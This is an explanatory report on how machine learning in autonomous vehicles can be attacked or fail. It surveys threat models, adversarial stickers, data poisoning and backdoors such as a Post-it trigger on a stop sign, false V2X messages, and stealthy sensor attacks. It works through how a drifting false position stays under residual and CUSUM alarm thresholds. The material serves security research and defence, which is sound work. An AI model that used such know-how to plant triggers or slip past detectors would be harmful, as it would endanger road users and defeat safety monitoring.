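# How machine learning in autonomous vehicles can be corrupted or fail: training, navigation, control and coordination

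## How an autonomous vehicle learns and decides

An autonomous vehicle observes its surroundings, chooses a path and operates its own steering, throttle and brakes. The usual scale of automation for road vehicles, from the engineering standards body SAE International, runs from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where the vehicle can drive itself on any road in any conditions. A level 4 vehicle also drives itself, but only within set limits, such as a given type of road. Robotaxis from the American company Waymo are level 4 vehicles, and by August 2026 they had driven more than 200 million miles fully autonomously, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Drones work in broadly the same way but use a different mix of sensors.

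Autonomous vehicles depend on machine learning because nobody can write rules that describe pedestrians in every kind of clothing, posture and lighting. A learned model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained model contains no readable rule for identifying a pedestrian that an engineer could check, and faults in the examples can cause driving errors.

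### From sensor data to the brakes

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second and needs roughly 14 metres to stop under hard braking. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb 25 metres ahead, the car has 11 metres, or 0.8 seconds, to detect the pedestrian, decide to brake and engage the brakes. The software that does this is called the driving stack, and it handles perception, localization, prediction, planning and control.

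The vehicle detects the pedestrian with cameras, LiDAR and radar. Dede, Hamon and colleagues (2021) compare these sensors in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a report for two European Union bodies. Cameras capture colour and texture but estimate distance poorly and work less well in low light and bad weather. LiDAR emits laser light and measures the reflections to produce a precise three-dimensional point cloud out to about 200 metres, but it doesn't capture colour. Radar works well in rain and fog and measures relative motion well, but its lateral resolution is too poor to show clearly whether the pedestrian is on the kerb or already in the lane. The stack fuses the data from all three.

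Perception turns this data into a list of objects. The standard tool for images is a convolutional neural network, which has layers of small filters learned from data. Early layers respond to edges, and later ones to more complex patterns. A detector built on such a network draws a box around the pedestrian and attaches a label and a confidence score. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame and estimates her direction and speed.

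Localization estimates the car's own position and heading. Satellite navigation gives a first estimate, but its signals don't reach into tunnels and bounce off tall buildings, so the car also uses motion sensors and compares landmarks with a stored map. If the estimate is off by a metre, the software may place a pedestrian on the pavement when she is standing in the lane.

Prediction assigns likelihoods to what the pedestrian may do next, such as crossing, stopping or stepping back. Planning uses those likelihoods to produce waypoints, a short list of future positions for the car with a speed at each. Control converts the waypoints into steering and brake commands, and adjusts those commands many times a second as the car's measured motion drifts from the plan.

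The role of machine learning in these steps has changed within a few years. In 2021 Dede and colleagues found it mostly in perception and described its use in planning and control as still at an early stage; planners relied heavily on hand-written search procedures and cost functions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned decoder that both predicts the behaviour of other road users and generates the car's own trajectory. A validation layer, which combines written rules with learned parts, checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Most designs still use hand-written equations for control.

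A wrong output from one learned component is a model-level failure. It becomes a system-level failure only if the whole vehicle does something unsafe or useless, such as hitting the pedestrian or stopping for no reason on a motorway. If the camera's detector misses her for a fifth of a second, the car loses 3 of its 11 spare metres but still stops in time, and the LiDAR may have detected her anyway. But errors can also grow as they pass from one component to the next. If the detector's bounding box jumps from side to side, the tracker calculates a false walking speed, the predictor extends that speed into a false path, and the planner steers to avoid a person who is not going that way. Knowing how often a detector errs is therefore not enough to predict how often the car will crash.

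### Modular, end-to-end and vision-language designs

The stack described so far is modular, meaning that separate components pass results to one another in a form engineers can read. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, treat the spread of errors between modules as this design's main safety problem. Maintenance is also a problem. Waymo began with separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, and its engineers found them unmaintainable at scale.

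An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one learned model that maps sensor data to a path or to control commands. Training can then adjust every part to improve driving, whereas a team building a modular system would tune the pedestrian detector only for detection. Tesla is the best-known advocate of this approach. Its head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, argues in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* that such a network can learn subtle value judgments from real driving. But an end-to-end model is less transparent. If the car fails to brake, there may be no list of detected objects to check for a missing pedestrian.

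Waymo's design falls between these two extremes. Its model trains as a whole and passes learned numerical representations between its parts, but it also outputs explicit objects and road elements for the validation layer to check. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that the company defends this choice by arguing that even the best models hallucinate and a car on the road cannot retry. NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to carmakers, runs an end-to-end stack beside a safety-certified perception and planning stack, including in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. All of these accounts come from companies defending their own designs, and they contain more arguments about architecture than measurements of it.

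The newest models add language. A vision-language model takes in images and text together, and a vision-language-action model also produces driving actions. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, but a model with broad general knowledge can signal that the car should turn round. Such models are too slow for real-time control, so Waymo uses one for deliberate reasoning and leaves the 0.8-second problems to a faster sensor-fusion network. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says these models are easier to interpret, but lists aligning symbolic reasoning with continuous control as an unsolved problem. A model's explanation in words is of little use to an investigator if it does not match the computation that produced the driving action.

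### From driving data to a released model

To build the models, developers first record drives and label each pedestrian, lane and sign. People once did most of this labelling by hand. Waymo now uses automatic labelling models, whose mistakes can pass into any model trained on their output. Developers then train the driving models and often fine-tune them, which means training a model with general abilities further on a narrower task. Waymo made its driving vision-language model by fine-tuning Google's Gemini on Waymo's own driving data. The largest models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the behaviour of large "teacher" models, and uses the student models to drive.

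Developers then test the model in simulation. Replaying a recorded drive shows what a new model would have done at each moment, but the recorded traffic does not react to it. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. If the simulated car brakes late, for example, the pedestrian is closer in the following frame. Developers also use closed-loop simulation to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes and penalises bad ones. Waymo (2026) introduced a generative model that produces camera and LiDAR data for these simulations, including scenes with a vehicle coming the wrong way down the road.

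Driving well in simulation predicts driving well on the road only to the extent that the simulation is realistic. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the developer Waabi claims a realism score of 99.7%, based on its own test comparing how a vehicle drives in simulation and in reality. Waabi's chief executive argues that simulators should be proven realistic before any regulator relies on simulated driving tests. That seems right, and a score from a company's own test does not prove that its simulator is realistic.

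Once a version passes its safety review, the operator releases it, typically as a wireless (over-the-air) update. A digital signature can confirm that the file came from the manufacturer, but not that the model inside is sound. A bad release can reach a whole fleet within days.

The fleet then sends back driving logs. At Waymo, a model named the Critic flags poor driving in these logs, and other software generates improved alternatives, which become training data for the next version. Waymo presents the Critic as a safeguard against the Driver evaluating itself, but the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from one foundation model, so a blind spot in that model could, in principle, appear in all three.

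### Links to the outside, and the ways in

A vehicle also uses information from beyond its own sensors. High-definition maps store lanes, signs and kerbs in advance; Waymo treats them as one more input, most helpful in poor visibility. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication sends radio messages between vehicles, or between vehicles and roadside equipment, and can carry position, speed and braking status. If a parked van hides a pedestrian, a car on the far side could report her. Engineers call this sharing of sensor data or detections collaborative perception. Operators of driverless fleets also employ remote assistance staff, who look at a vehicle's camera images and advise it when it cannot interpret a scene. If no advice comes, the vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state that usually means a stop.

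Each of these links, and each step in driving and in training, can fail through someone's action or without it.

| Point in the chain | Deliberate corruption | Failure without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | False light or radio signals | Glare, dirt, heavy rain |
| Perception | Altered signs or objects | Objects absent from the training data |
| Localization and maps | False satellite signals, altered map data | Tunnels, outdated maps |
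| Prediction and planning | Road users who stage misleading movements | Rare behaviour, errors from earlier steps |
| Control | Tampered commands | Software bugs, worn brakes |
| V2X and remote assistance | False messages | Lost connection, mistaken advice |
| Data and labels | Planted or mislabelled examples | Labelling mistakes, gaps in coverage |
| Training and fine-tuning | Tampered code or supplied models | Programming errors |
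| Simulation and release | A substituted model or update | Unrealistic tests, a faulty release |
| Data from the fleet | Scenes staged for the recording | Unrepresentative samples |

### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

In an evasion attack, one of a few basic forms of attack on the learned parts, the attacker changes the model's input but not the model itself. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe the classic version as an optimization problem. Let f(x) be the label that a model gives to an image x. The attacker looks for the smallest change δ for which f(x + δ) = t, where t is a wrong label the attacker has chosen. A person still recognises the original object in the altered image. On a road, the change has to work at different distances and angles and in different lighting,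 and researchers have achieved this with black and white stickers on road signs. An object detector is harder to fool than a sign classifier because the attacker has to fool it across many candidate boxes of different sizes.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker corrupts the training data or updates. In the simplest form, someone with access to the labels marks pictures of temporary stop signs as advertisements, and the trained model ignores such signs. Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal poisoning that damages performance everywhere, but poisoning aimed at a few cases is much harder to notice. Attackers can also poison a model that is retrained on data collected during use. Vassilev and colleagues describe this for industrial control systems, where an attacker can feed misleading signals to a detector that learns from its own operation. A fleet that learns from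 its own recordings is similarly exposed, though the corrupted data would have to get past the operator's filtering and testing.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Attackers commonly plant it by poisoning the training data with images that contain the trigger and carry a false label, which teaches the model to connect the two. *BadNets* (2017), the standard road example, trained traffic-sign models that classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used a single photograph and no car, so it shows only that the model failed. High accuracy on ordinary signs is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor, because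 test images without the trigger don't activate it.

### Three causes that look alike

The car in the pedestrian example could brake too late for several reasons. The pedestrian might be wearing a pattern designed to defeat the detector, or carrying a large mirror, something no training image included. A clock fault might also delay the LiDAR data by half a second, so that the fusion software combines data from two different moments. A bystander would see the same accident in each case. A system can likewise miss a stop sign because of an attack or ordinary conditions. Dede and colleagues mention stickers that prevent recognition, and also a sign that a system might ignore because snow covers part of it.

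These causes need different remedies. More varied training data helps with mirrors and snow, and a software correction fixes the clock, but an attacker can respond to a repair by looking for another weakness. A scene that defeats the detector by chance once in ten million miles may defeat it every day if somebody learns to arrange it, so a good record in normal service is weak evidence that the detector can resist attack.

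To tell the causes apart, investigators need the recorded sensor data, the exact software version and the history of the training data. They can start by replaying the recording through the same software. If the detector now finds the pedestrian, the cause was probably timing or hardware. If it misses her again, the cause is the scene or the model. Even then, investigators may mistake a backdoor for an accidental flaw. Vassilev and colleagues report a finding that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender makes a further assumption about the attack.

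## What attackers are assumed to know, reach and want

Testing whether a vehicle is secure requires assumptions about the attacker. A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to reach. For example, a company's claim that its cars resist stickers on stop signs is much stronger if the people who designed the stickers had a copy of the car's sign detector than if they were guessing.

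### Goals

The obvious goal is to cause a crash. In the example of the pedestrian who steps off the kerb, the attacker has to hide her from the whole driving stack, both camera and LiDAR, for more than 0.8 seconds. An attacker who wants a needless stop instead has to make the stack detect an obstacle that isn't there. This may be easier, because a cautious planner may brake when its sensors disagree. On a motorway, the stop can itself lead to a crash.

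Other attackers want the vehicle to keep moving, but along the wrong route. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker who tries to hijack a vehicle by driving in front of it with a large screen on the rear of the attacker's car, observing how the victim responds and adjusting the pattern on the screen. Hijacking is harder than causing a crash in one respect, because the attacker has to produce a series of plausible errors rather than a single bad one.

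An attacker may also want to exclude a vehicle from a group. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes a scheme in which vehicles report suspicious messages to a central authority, which investigates and can revoke the sender's certificates so that other vehicles stop trusting it. In principle, an attacker could get an honest vehicle excluded by filing false reports about it or by corrupting its position estimate so that its own messages become wrong. The group would then lose a source of accurate information even though no learned model had failed.

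Attackers also differ in how precisely they choose the failure. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack targeted if it forces a particular wrong output to produce a particular failure. For example, a patch might reverse the sign of the predicted steering angle so that the car leaves its lane. In an untargeted attack, the attacker causes any wrong output without choosing how the car will fail. Targeted attacks require more knowledge of the vehicle. Their success rates aren't comparable with those of untargeted attacks, for which almost any misbehaviour can count as a success.

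Some attackers' goals have no immediate effect on driving. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) covers model theft and attempts to find out which data trained a model. Model theft matters for safety mainly because it makes later attacks easier.

### Knowledge of the model and of the vehicle

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues distinguish an attacker's knowledge of the learned model from knowledge of the whole vehicle. For the model, a white-box attacker has the code that created it and the data that trained and tested it, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. For the whole vehicle, a white-box attacker has all source code, hardware specifications, models and data, while a black-box attacker sees only what enters the sensors and what the steering and brakes do. A grey-box attacker has part of the white-box information,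 such as the code of some components.

White-box access lets an attacker use the model's gradients to calculate a harmful input. In an evasion attack, the attacker adds a change δ to an image x so that the model outputs a chosen wrong label t. Let L(δ) measure how far the model's output for x + δ is from t. The gradient ∇L(δ) gives the rate at which L changes with each pixel. The attacker replaces δ with δ − α∇L(δ), where α is a small step size, and repeats this until the model outputs t, trimming δ whenever it grows large enough to be noticed.

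A black-box attacker can't calculate the gradient directly, but Gupta and Passerone describe three alternatives. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the change on a substitute model and hopes it also fools the target. In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the target many times and uses its confidence scores to improve the change. In a decision-based attack, the attacker uses only the model's final answers. A car in traffic doesn't report confidence scores to bystanders, so an attacker who relies on queries would probably have to buy the same car or obtain its software.

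Researchers have good reason to assume an attacker who knows more than a real one is likely to, because a defence that withstands someone with full knowledge of the model should also withstand less informed attackers using the same kind of attack. However, a successful attack that relies on full knowledge, called a white-box attack, proves that a harmful input exists, but not that an outsider could find it.

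The most common assumption in this research is that the attacker has white-box access to the model but black-box access to the vehicle. Such an attacker can calculate a pattern that defeats the pedestrian detector but doesn't know whether the LiDAR, the tracker or a separate emergency brake will compensate for the error. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), on pedestrians who act together to fool a car, makes the same distinction between model and system.

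Other works use the same labels differently. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on perception, defines white-box knowledge as knowledge of the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, and doesn't mention the training data. Someone who downloads a trained model without its data is therefore a white-box attacker in that review, but not clearly one under the definition of Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues. The grey-box attacker in *Beyond Crash* infers the driving model's likely design from the car's make and public information, and sees neither the model's live outputs nor its planned route.

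How much an attacker is assumed to know also depends on the sensor. *SoK* finds that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar assume white-box access. Evidence that an attacker can fool a camera without knowing the model's internals therefore does not show that the same attacker could fool a vehicle that also depends on LiDAR and radar.

### Four kinds of access

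An attacker can change the roadside scene without touching the vehicle, using a patch on a sign, false lane markings, an oddly shaped object or a screen on another car. Gupta and Passerone regard sensor inputs as the most exposed part of a vision system, because such objects are cheap and an attacker can use them in many places. Designing a patch usually requires access to the model, though putting one up does not, so their claim that these attacks need no such access is only partly true. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues list ten attacks that manipulate the environment, and seven of them use white-box access to the model.

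Studies of altered scenes therefore tend to assume that the attacker already has the model and doesn't need to steal or reconstruct it. They may also ignore road workers, police and other drivers, who could notice a strange object and remove it. By printing the pattern and filming it from a moving car, researchers can show that it still works when distance, angle and light change. To show that an outsider could design it, they would also have to succeed without access to the target model.

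Interfering with sensors means sending light or radio signals that a sensor registers as real measurements. The attacker needs no foothold inside the vehicle, but must have a clear line to the sensor or be within radio range. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability required as low for deceiving a camera with a printed patch, medium for LiDAR and medium to high for radar. A bench test with a real sensor can show that a false signal registers as intended. A simulation in which researchers insert the false measurements directly can show how the driving stack would react, but it leaves out the difficulty of aiming at a moving car.

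Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) try to connect these two kinds of evidence in *SoK*, a separate review with the same short title. Their graph traces how a sensor error passes through perception or localization to planning and control, and marks the conditions for each step. The analysis produced eight findings, including limits on the feasibility of sensor attacks, and identified twelve attack routes that earlier work had overlooked. The team confirmed several in small experiments. Security researchers in a pilot study considered the graph faithful and useful for qualitative analysis, but it doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed.

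A third attacker joins the vehicle network with a valid identity. *SECREDAS* (2023), on the security of cooperative driving, describes the usual protection, in which each vehicle receives a pair of cryptographic keys and a certificate from a trusted body and signs every message it sends. The signature shows that a certified vehicle sent the message and that nobody altered it in transit, but not that its content is true. The owner of a certified car could change the coordinates in its messages so that the car seems to be very close to another vehicle, which may then brake hard.

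A car with a damaged satellite receiver can send the same false position as an attacker. *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems for 5G and Beyond* (2022) calls both cases misbehaviour, whereas *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) reserves the word for malicious senders and notes that usage varies. The difference matters when researchers test a detector, because a broken receiver's errors are unrelated to how it works, while an attacker can choose false values that stay just inside the detector's limits. Formal models assume the worst case, a Byzantine member that may send anything.

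This threat model assumes the attacker already has a certificate, which may require no more than buying a car. It must also specify how many identities one attacker controls, and a defence based on majority voting depends entirely on that number. The results can show what false content in messages does when the cryptography works perfectly, but they have little bearing on vehicles that don't receive such messages or act on them.

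The fourth attacker is assumed to already have access to the vehicle's computers. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, call this assumption a post-compromise threat model. Their attacker knows the perception model completely, can read and change traffic on the vehicle's internal network, can alter data between the camera, the model and the controller, and can delay or drop camera frames. The attacker can't modify the hardware and tries to avoid detection.

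This threat model assumes the attacker has already broken in, which may be the hardest part of the attack. An attacker who can then overwrite the steering command doesn't need to fool the machine learning model that produces it. Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods. They also projected false lane lines onto the road, which requires no break-in, so their post-compromise label doesn't describe all of their tests.

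Experiments that assume an intruder already has access can show how damage spreads and where a monitor might detect it. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found that different attacks left distinguishable traces in steering, computing load and frame rate. Their vehicles were small research platforms with one camera and no special defences, and travelled at 1 to 2 metres per second. The results can't show how often intruders get in, or how a full-size car with several kinds of sensor would respond.

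Attackers can also gain inside access before the vehicle is built. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues put attackers who alter training data in a separate group, and suggest that they might break into the developer's computers or have an accomplice on its staff.

### What 21 papers can show

To find out which of these assumptions researchers make in practice, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched three databases for work from January 2017 to January 2024. The search returned 9,748 papers, and screening by venue left 1,125. They cut these to 30 by screening titles and then abstracts, and followed references and citations to bring the number to 50. They read all 50 and kept 21.

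The team kept only papers that attacked a learned component, ran the attack on a real or simulated vehicle and reported a system-level failure. This excluded attacks that only blind a sensor, tests on image datasets and studies that mounted a camera on a manually driven car. These rules suit the team's question, but they also affect the counts.

| Feature | Papers (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Attack on perception | 13 |
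| Attack on an end-to-end model | 7 |
| Attack on prediction and planning | 1 |
| Attack on learned localization or control | 0 |
| Cars | 18 |
| Drones (one paper also covers cars) | 3 |
| White-box access to the model in at least one attack | 18 |
| Black-box access to the model only | 3 |
| Black-box access to the whole vehicle | 18 |

The counts are good evidence about research effort. Researchers had many ready-made methods for attacking image models, and most researchers worked in simulators, which are cheaper and safer than roads. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that nobody attacked learned localization because it is hard to simulate faithfully. Their own inclusion rules probably contributed, because they would normally have excluded papers on GNSS spoofing, in which false satellite signals lead a receiver to a wrong position. This spoofing attacks the receiver and not a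 learned model.

The team goes further and treats the large number of attacks on object detection and tracking as a sign that this is the most vulnerable part of the vehicle, which doesn't follow. Thirteen papers on perception and none on localization could mean that localization is secure or that few people have tried to attack it. Failed attacks are also less likely to be published.

Risk depends on how many people attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how much harm follows. A count of papers measures none of these. An attack that thousands of car owners could carry out may matter more than a dozen that require a stolen model, but it would add only one paper to the count. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also note that risk depends on likelihood as well as damage, and that many papers don't state their threat model clearly enough for a reader to judge the risk.

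The team often had to infer the attacker's position from the description of the algorithm, and the attacker's knowledge was one of the categories its members disagreed on most at first. Some classifications remain debatable. One attack uses the vehicle's acceleration limits, steering rates and sensor positions, but the team classifies the attacker's knowledge of the vehicle as black-box. The text also lists this attack among those that manipulate the model's input from inside the vehicle, but the accompanying table describes it as using patches on stop signs and pedestrians' shirts.

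The team advises manufacturers not to rely on keeping a vehicle's design secret, because nearly all the attacks worked without detailed knowledge of the vehicle. This advice is sound for the vehicle as a whole. But in 18 of the 21 papers the attacker had the model itself, so they are weak evidence that keeping the model secret is useless.

### Starting from the vehicle instead

Layer-based threat modelling starts from the vehicle's functions and lists what could go wrong in each, so it can reveal weaknesses that nobody has studied, which a survey of published attacks can't. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, adapt a method developed for networked devices and divide the vehicle into seven layers: the driver interface, control, decision-making, data fusion, perception, communication and a coordinator that keeps the others consistent. For each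 layer they list points of attack, possible effects and defences. In the control layer, an intruder could inject steering or brake commands and silently change how the car moves. Defences include checking software integrity and monitoring the commands.

This method covers control, which none of the 21 papers attacked through a learned model, and it makes a designer consider communication and the driver's controls. But the list doesn't state what the attacker must know or how likely each attack is, so a reader can't tell rare attacks from common ones. This missing information can change the choice of defence. Tsai and colleagues list redundant sensors as a defence for perception, but elsewhere in the chapter they write that redundancy helps against random attacks but not against a deliberate attacker who knows the sensor. They tested only two of the seven layers, perception and data fusion.

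Gupta and Passerone organise their survey around the life of a vision system, from data collection to use on the road. They start from sixteen known points of attack on biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers, and map them to the parts of a vehicle's vision system. This gives them three areas open to attack (data, models and inputs) and eight types of attack. Their scheme includes poisoning and theft, which often happen long before the car moves, but it leaves out most of planning and control.

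They also compare how much effort attacks require. Among attacks on the model, they consider tampering with its parameters or logic the most direct danger to safety, because the attacker can cause wrong outputs on demand. Unlike a printed patch, such tampering usually requires privileged access. This ranking is closer to a risk assessment than a count of papers is, but it rests on judgement rather than records of attempted attacks. A manufacturer would still have to estimate how many people could obtain its model or break into its vehicles.

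## Mathematical models of attacks on estimation and control

Once a threat model specifies what an attacker knows and can access, researchers can use mathematics to calculate a limit on the harm that attacker could do. A theorem applies to every vehicle that meets its assumptions, including untested ones, but guarantees nothing for vehicles that don't. Researchers have built separate models of false readings that cause localization errors, learned driving policies that act on false observations, and attackers who make a vehicle switch driving modes.

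### How a false position stays below the alarm

Localization software can't determine a car's exact position, so it estimates it by combining a prediction with each new measurement. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which adds the movement expected from the car's speed and steering to the previous estimate and uses the result to predict the sensor reading, ŷ. The difference between the actual reading y and this prediction, r = y − ŷ, is the residual. The filter then moves its estimate by K × r, where K is the Kalman gain. With a gain of 0 the reading has no effect, and with a gain of 1 it is used in full. The filter calculates K from the noise its designers expect in the sensor and in the car's motion.

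For a whole vehicle, the same steps use matrices, written here as A, B and C. The state x is a list of quantities that changes as x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + noise, where u is the control command, and the sensors report y(k) = Cx(k) + noise. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) applies this model to lane keeping in a passenger car. The state includes the car's heading, rate of turn and distance from the lane centre.

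The residual can also be used to detect attacks. A simple detector raises an alarm when the residual is larger than a threshold τ. With several sensors, engineers often scale the residuals by their normal spread and combine them into one number for a chi-squared test. Sensors are noisy even when no one is attacking them, so any useful threshold must tolerate some error. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) gives the exact relation between the threshold and the rate of false alarms when the noise follows a normal distribution. If residuals exceed the threshold 1% of the time without an attack and the filter updates ten times a second, a false alarm occurs about every ten seconds. A car that braked at each one would be useless, so designers have to raise the threshold or wait for repeated alarms.

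An attacker can use this tolerance. In a hypothetical filter with a gain of 0.2, an alarm threshold of 0.3 metres and ten updates a second, a false reading that jumps by 1 metre sets off the alarm. But if the attacker always places the false reading 0.2 metres to the left of the filter's prediction, the residual stays at 0.2 metres and no alarm sounds. Each update still moves the estimate by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 metres, so after 25 updates, or 2.5 seconds, the estimate is 1 metre wrong.

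For this to work, the false reading has to keep moving away from the true position. If the attacker added a constant 0.2 metres to the true position, the estimate would settle 0.2 metres off. In the drifting attack, each false reading starts from a prediction already corrupted by the earlier ones, so the error keeps growing.

The controller steers to keep the estimated position in the middle of the lane, so as the estimate drifts left, the car moves right. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so an error of 1 metre puts it over the line. No physical force returns the car to the centre, so it stays off-centre until somebody steers it back. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves that in such a system the true state can diverge while the estimator remains stable.

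### Which attacks no detector can catch

In *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) assume a system without noise and look for attacks that no detector could catch. They prove that an attack is undetectable if the sensor readings during the attack match those the unattacked system would produce from a different starting state. For example, suppose an attack shifts every position reading 1 metre to the left from the moment the software starts. A car that really started 1 metre further left would produce the same readings, so no calculation on those readings can distinguish the two cases.

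The drifting attack doesn't meet this strict condition. Without noise, the residuals would be zero unless there was an attack, so a steady residual of 0.2 metres would reveal it immediately. The attack succeeds only because the threshold allows for noise. Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that an attack that is undetectable without noise stays undetectable with it, but that noise can also hide other attacks.

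A monitor that only compares sensor readings taken at the same instant misses any attack on the motion itself. One that checks readings over time is much harder to evade, because the attacker has to imitate the system's dynamics at every moment. A defender can also add a secret test signal, such as tiny steering movements, and look for the response in the readings. This catches an attacker who replays old recordings, but Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that it doesn't help against the worst-case attacker. Their proof applies to linear systems, in which the responses to the test signal and the attack add up, so the attacker can ignore the signal. It doesn't cover a tyre close to its limit of grip, which behaves nonlinearly.

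Their attacker knows the system's equations and its full state at all times, and can in principle corrupt any measurement. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) restricts the attacker to some of the sensors and adds the noise back to the model. It derives a necessary and sufficient condition for the attacker to be able to destabilise a linear system with a Kalman filter without setting off its detector. (According to a note on the paper's web page, the proof of one theorem is wrong but the theorem is correct. The note links to a sketch of a new proof.) Pasqualetti and colleagues describe such attacks as hiding an unstable mode, a motion that grows by itself unless the controller corrects it, like the fall of a balanced broom. *On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2016) treats the attacker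 as a kind of controller who must disturb the system without setting off an alarm.

For a car, it matters a great deal whether the attacker can reach every sensor. If the example included a second position sensor that the attacker couldn't reach, also with a gain of 0.2, the drift would stop once the estimate was 0.2 metres wrong. Each correct reading would then pull the estimate back by 0.04 metres, as much as each false one adds. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) extends the theory to nonlinear vehicles that steer partly by camera images, and finds that a stealthy attacker may need to corrupt other sensors as well as perception. Experiments have to test whether satellite spoofing can overcome the mix of sensors in real positioning software.

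### Adding up small residuals

The detector in the example checks each residual r without considering earlier ones. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) found in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that most earlier work used such tests. The alternative is a cumulative test, usually called CUSUM, which keeps a running score S. At each update, S becomes S + |r| − b, or zero if that is negative, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance b stops ordinary noise from adding up.

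Let b be 0.05 metres and the threshold for S 0.3 metres. A residual held at 0.2 metres now adds 0.15 metres to the score at each update and sets off the alarm on the third, when the estimate has moved only 0.12 metres. An attacker who knows the test will instead use one residual of 0.35 metres to bring the score exactly to its limit, then keep the residual at 0.05 metres. The estimate moves 0.07 metres on the first update and 0.01 metres on each later one, so an error of 1 metre takes 94 updates, or 9.4 seconds. Against the simple test, the same attacker would hold the residual at 0.3 metres and need only 1.7 seconds.

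The cumulative test therefore gives another sensor or a driver more time to notice the drift, but doesn't stop it. Designers can't make b as small as they like, because it has to exceed the average size of the residuals in normal driving, or the score would climb even without an attack. A noisier sensor needs a larger b, which allows a faster attack.

Detection rate cannot measure how well a defence works against this attacker, who is by definition never detected. Urbina and colleagues instead measure how far an undetected attacker can push the system per unit of time, and weigh this against the average time between false alarms. In one test on a room-sized physical water treatment plant, the attacker under-reported the level in a tank, which would overflow if the error reached 0.3 metres. The simple test prevented an overflow only with thresholds so low that false alarms were frequent, while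 the cumulative test prevented it with about one false alarm every 170 minutes. A water tank changes slowly enough for an engineer to check each alarm, but a robotaxi that stopped without cause every three hours would be a hazard.

Tests at the plant also showed that the defence depends on how well the defender models the physics. A linear model of the water's acidity caught every crude attack, but a careful attacker could still push the pH below 5, where the acid damages the filters, in under three minutes. With the best nonlinear model, the pH stayed above that level for more than five minutes. If a vehicle's software predicts motion badly, for example on ice, it needs a wider tolerance for prediction errors, which lets an attacker do more without being detected.

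### How much the attacker has to know

Urbina and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the physical model, the test and the threshold, so their results are an upper limit on harm. Such knowledge helps an attacker avoid detection. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence in noisy linear systems* (2026) compares two constant false offsets that cause estimation errors of similar size. The offset calculated from the filter's equations crosses the alarm threshold briefly and then stays below it, while the random one stays above it.

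The two 2026 papers on vehicles design attacks without a model of the car, but they only partly remove the need for this knowledge. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that such an attacker can't directly enforce the limit on the residual, because it depends on the detector's statistics. The attack therefore keeps to a margin small enough to be safe in every direction, but the correct size of that margin depends on the same statistics. In the lane-keeping study, the sensor values travel together in one message on the car's internal network. An attacker inside that network controls all the relevant readings, which removes the protection that an uncorrupted second sensor would provide.

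Even the upper limit depends on how stealth is defined. The calculations so far assume an attacker who never causes an alarm. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) also considers an attacker who causes alarms exactly as often as noise alone would. This attacker can produce arbitrarily large errors unless the defender adds other checks, because a simple alarm records that a residual crossed the threshold but not by how much.

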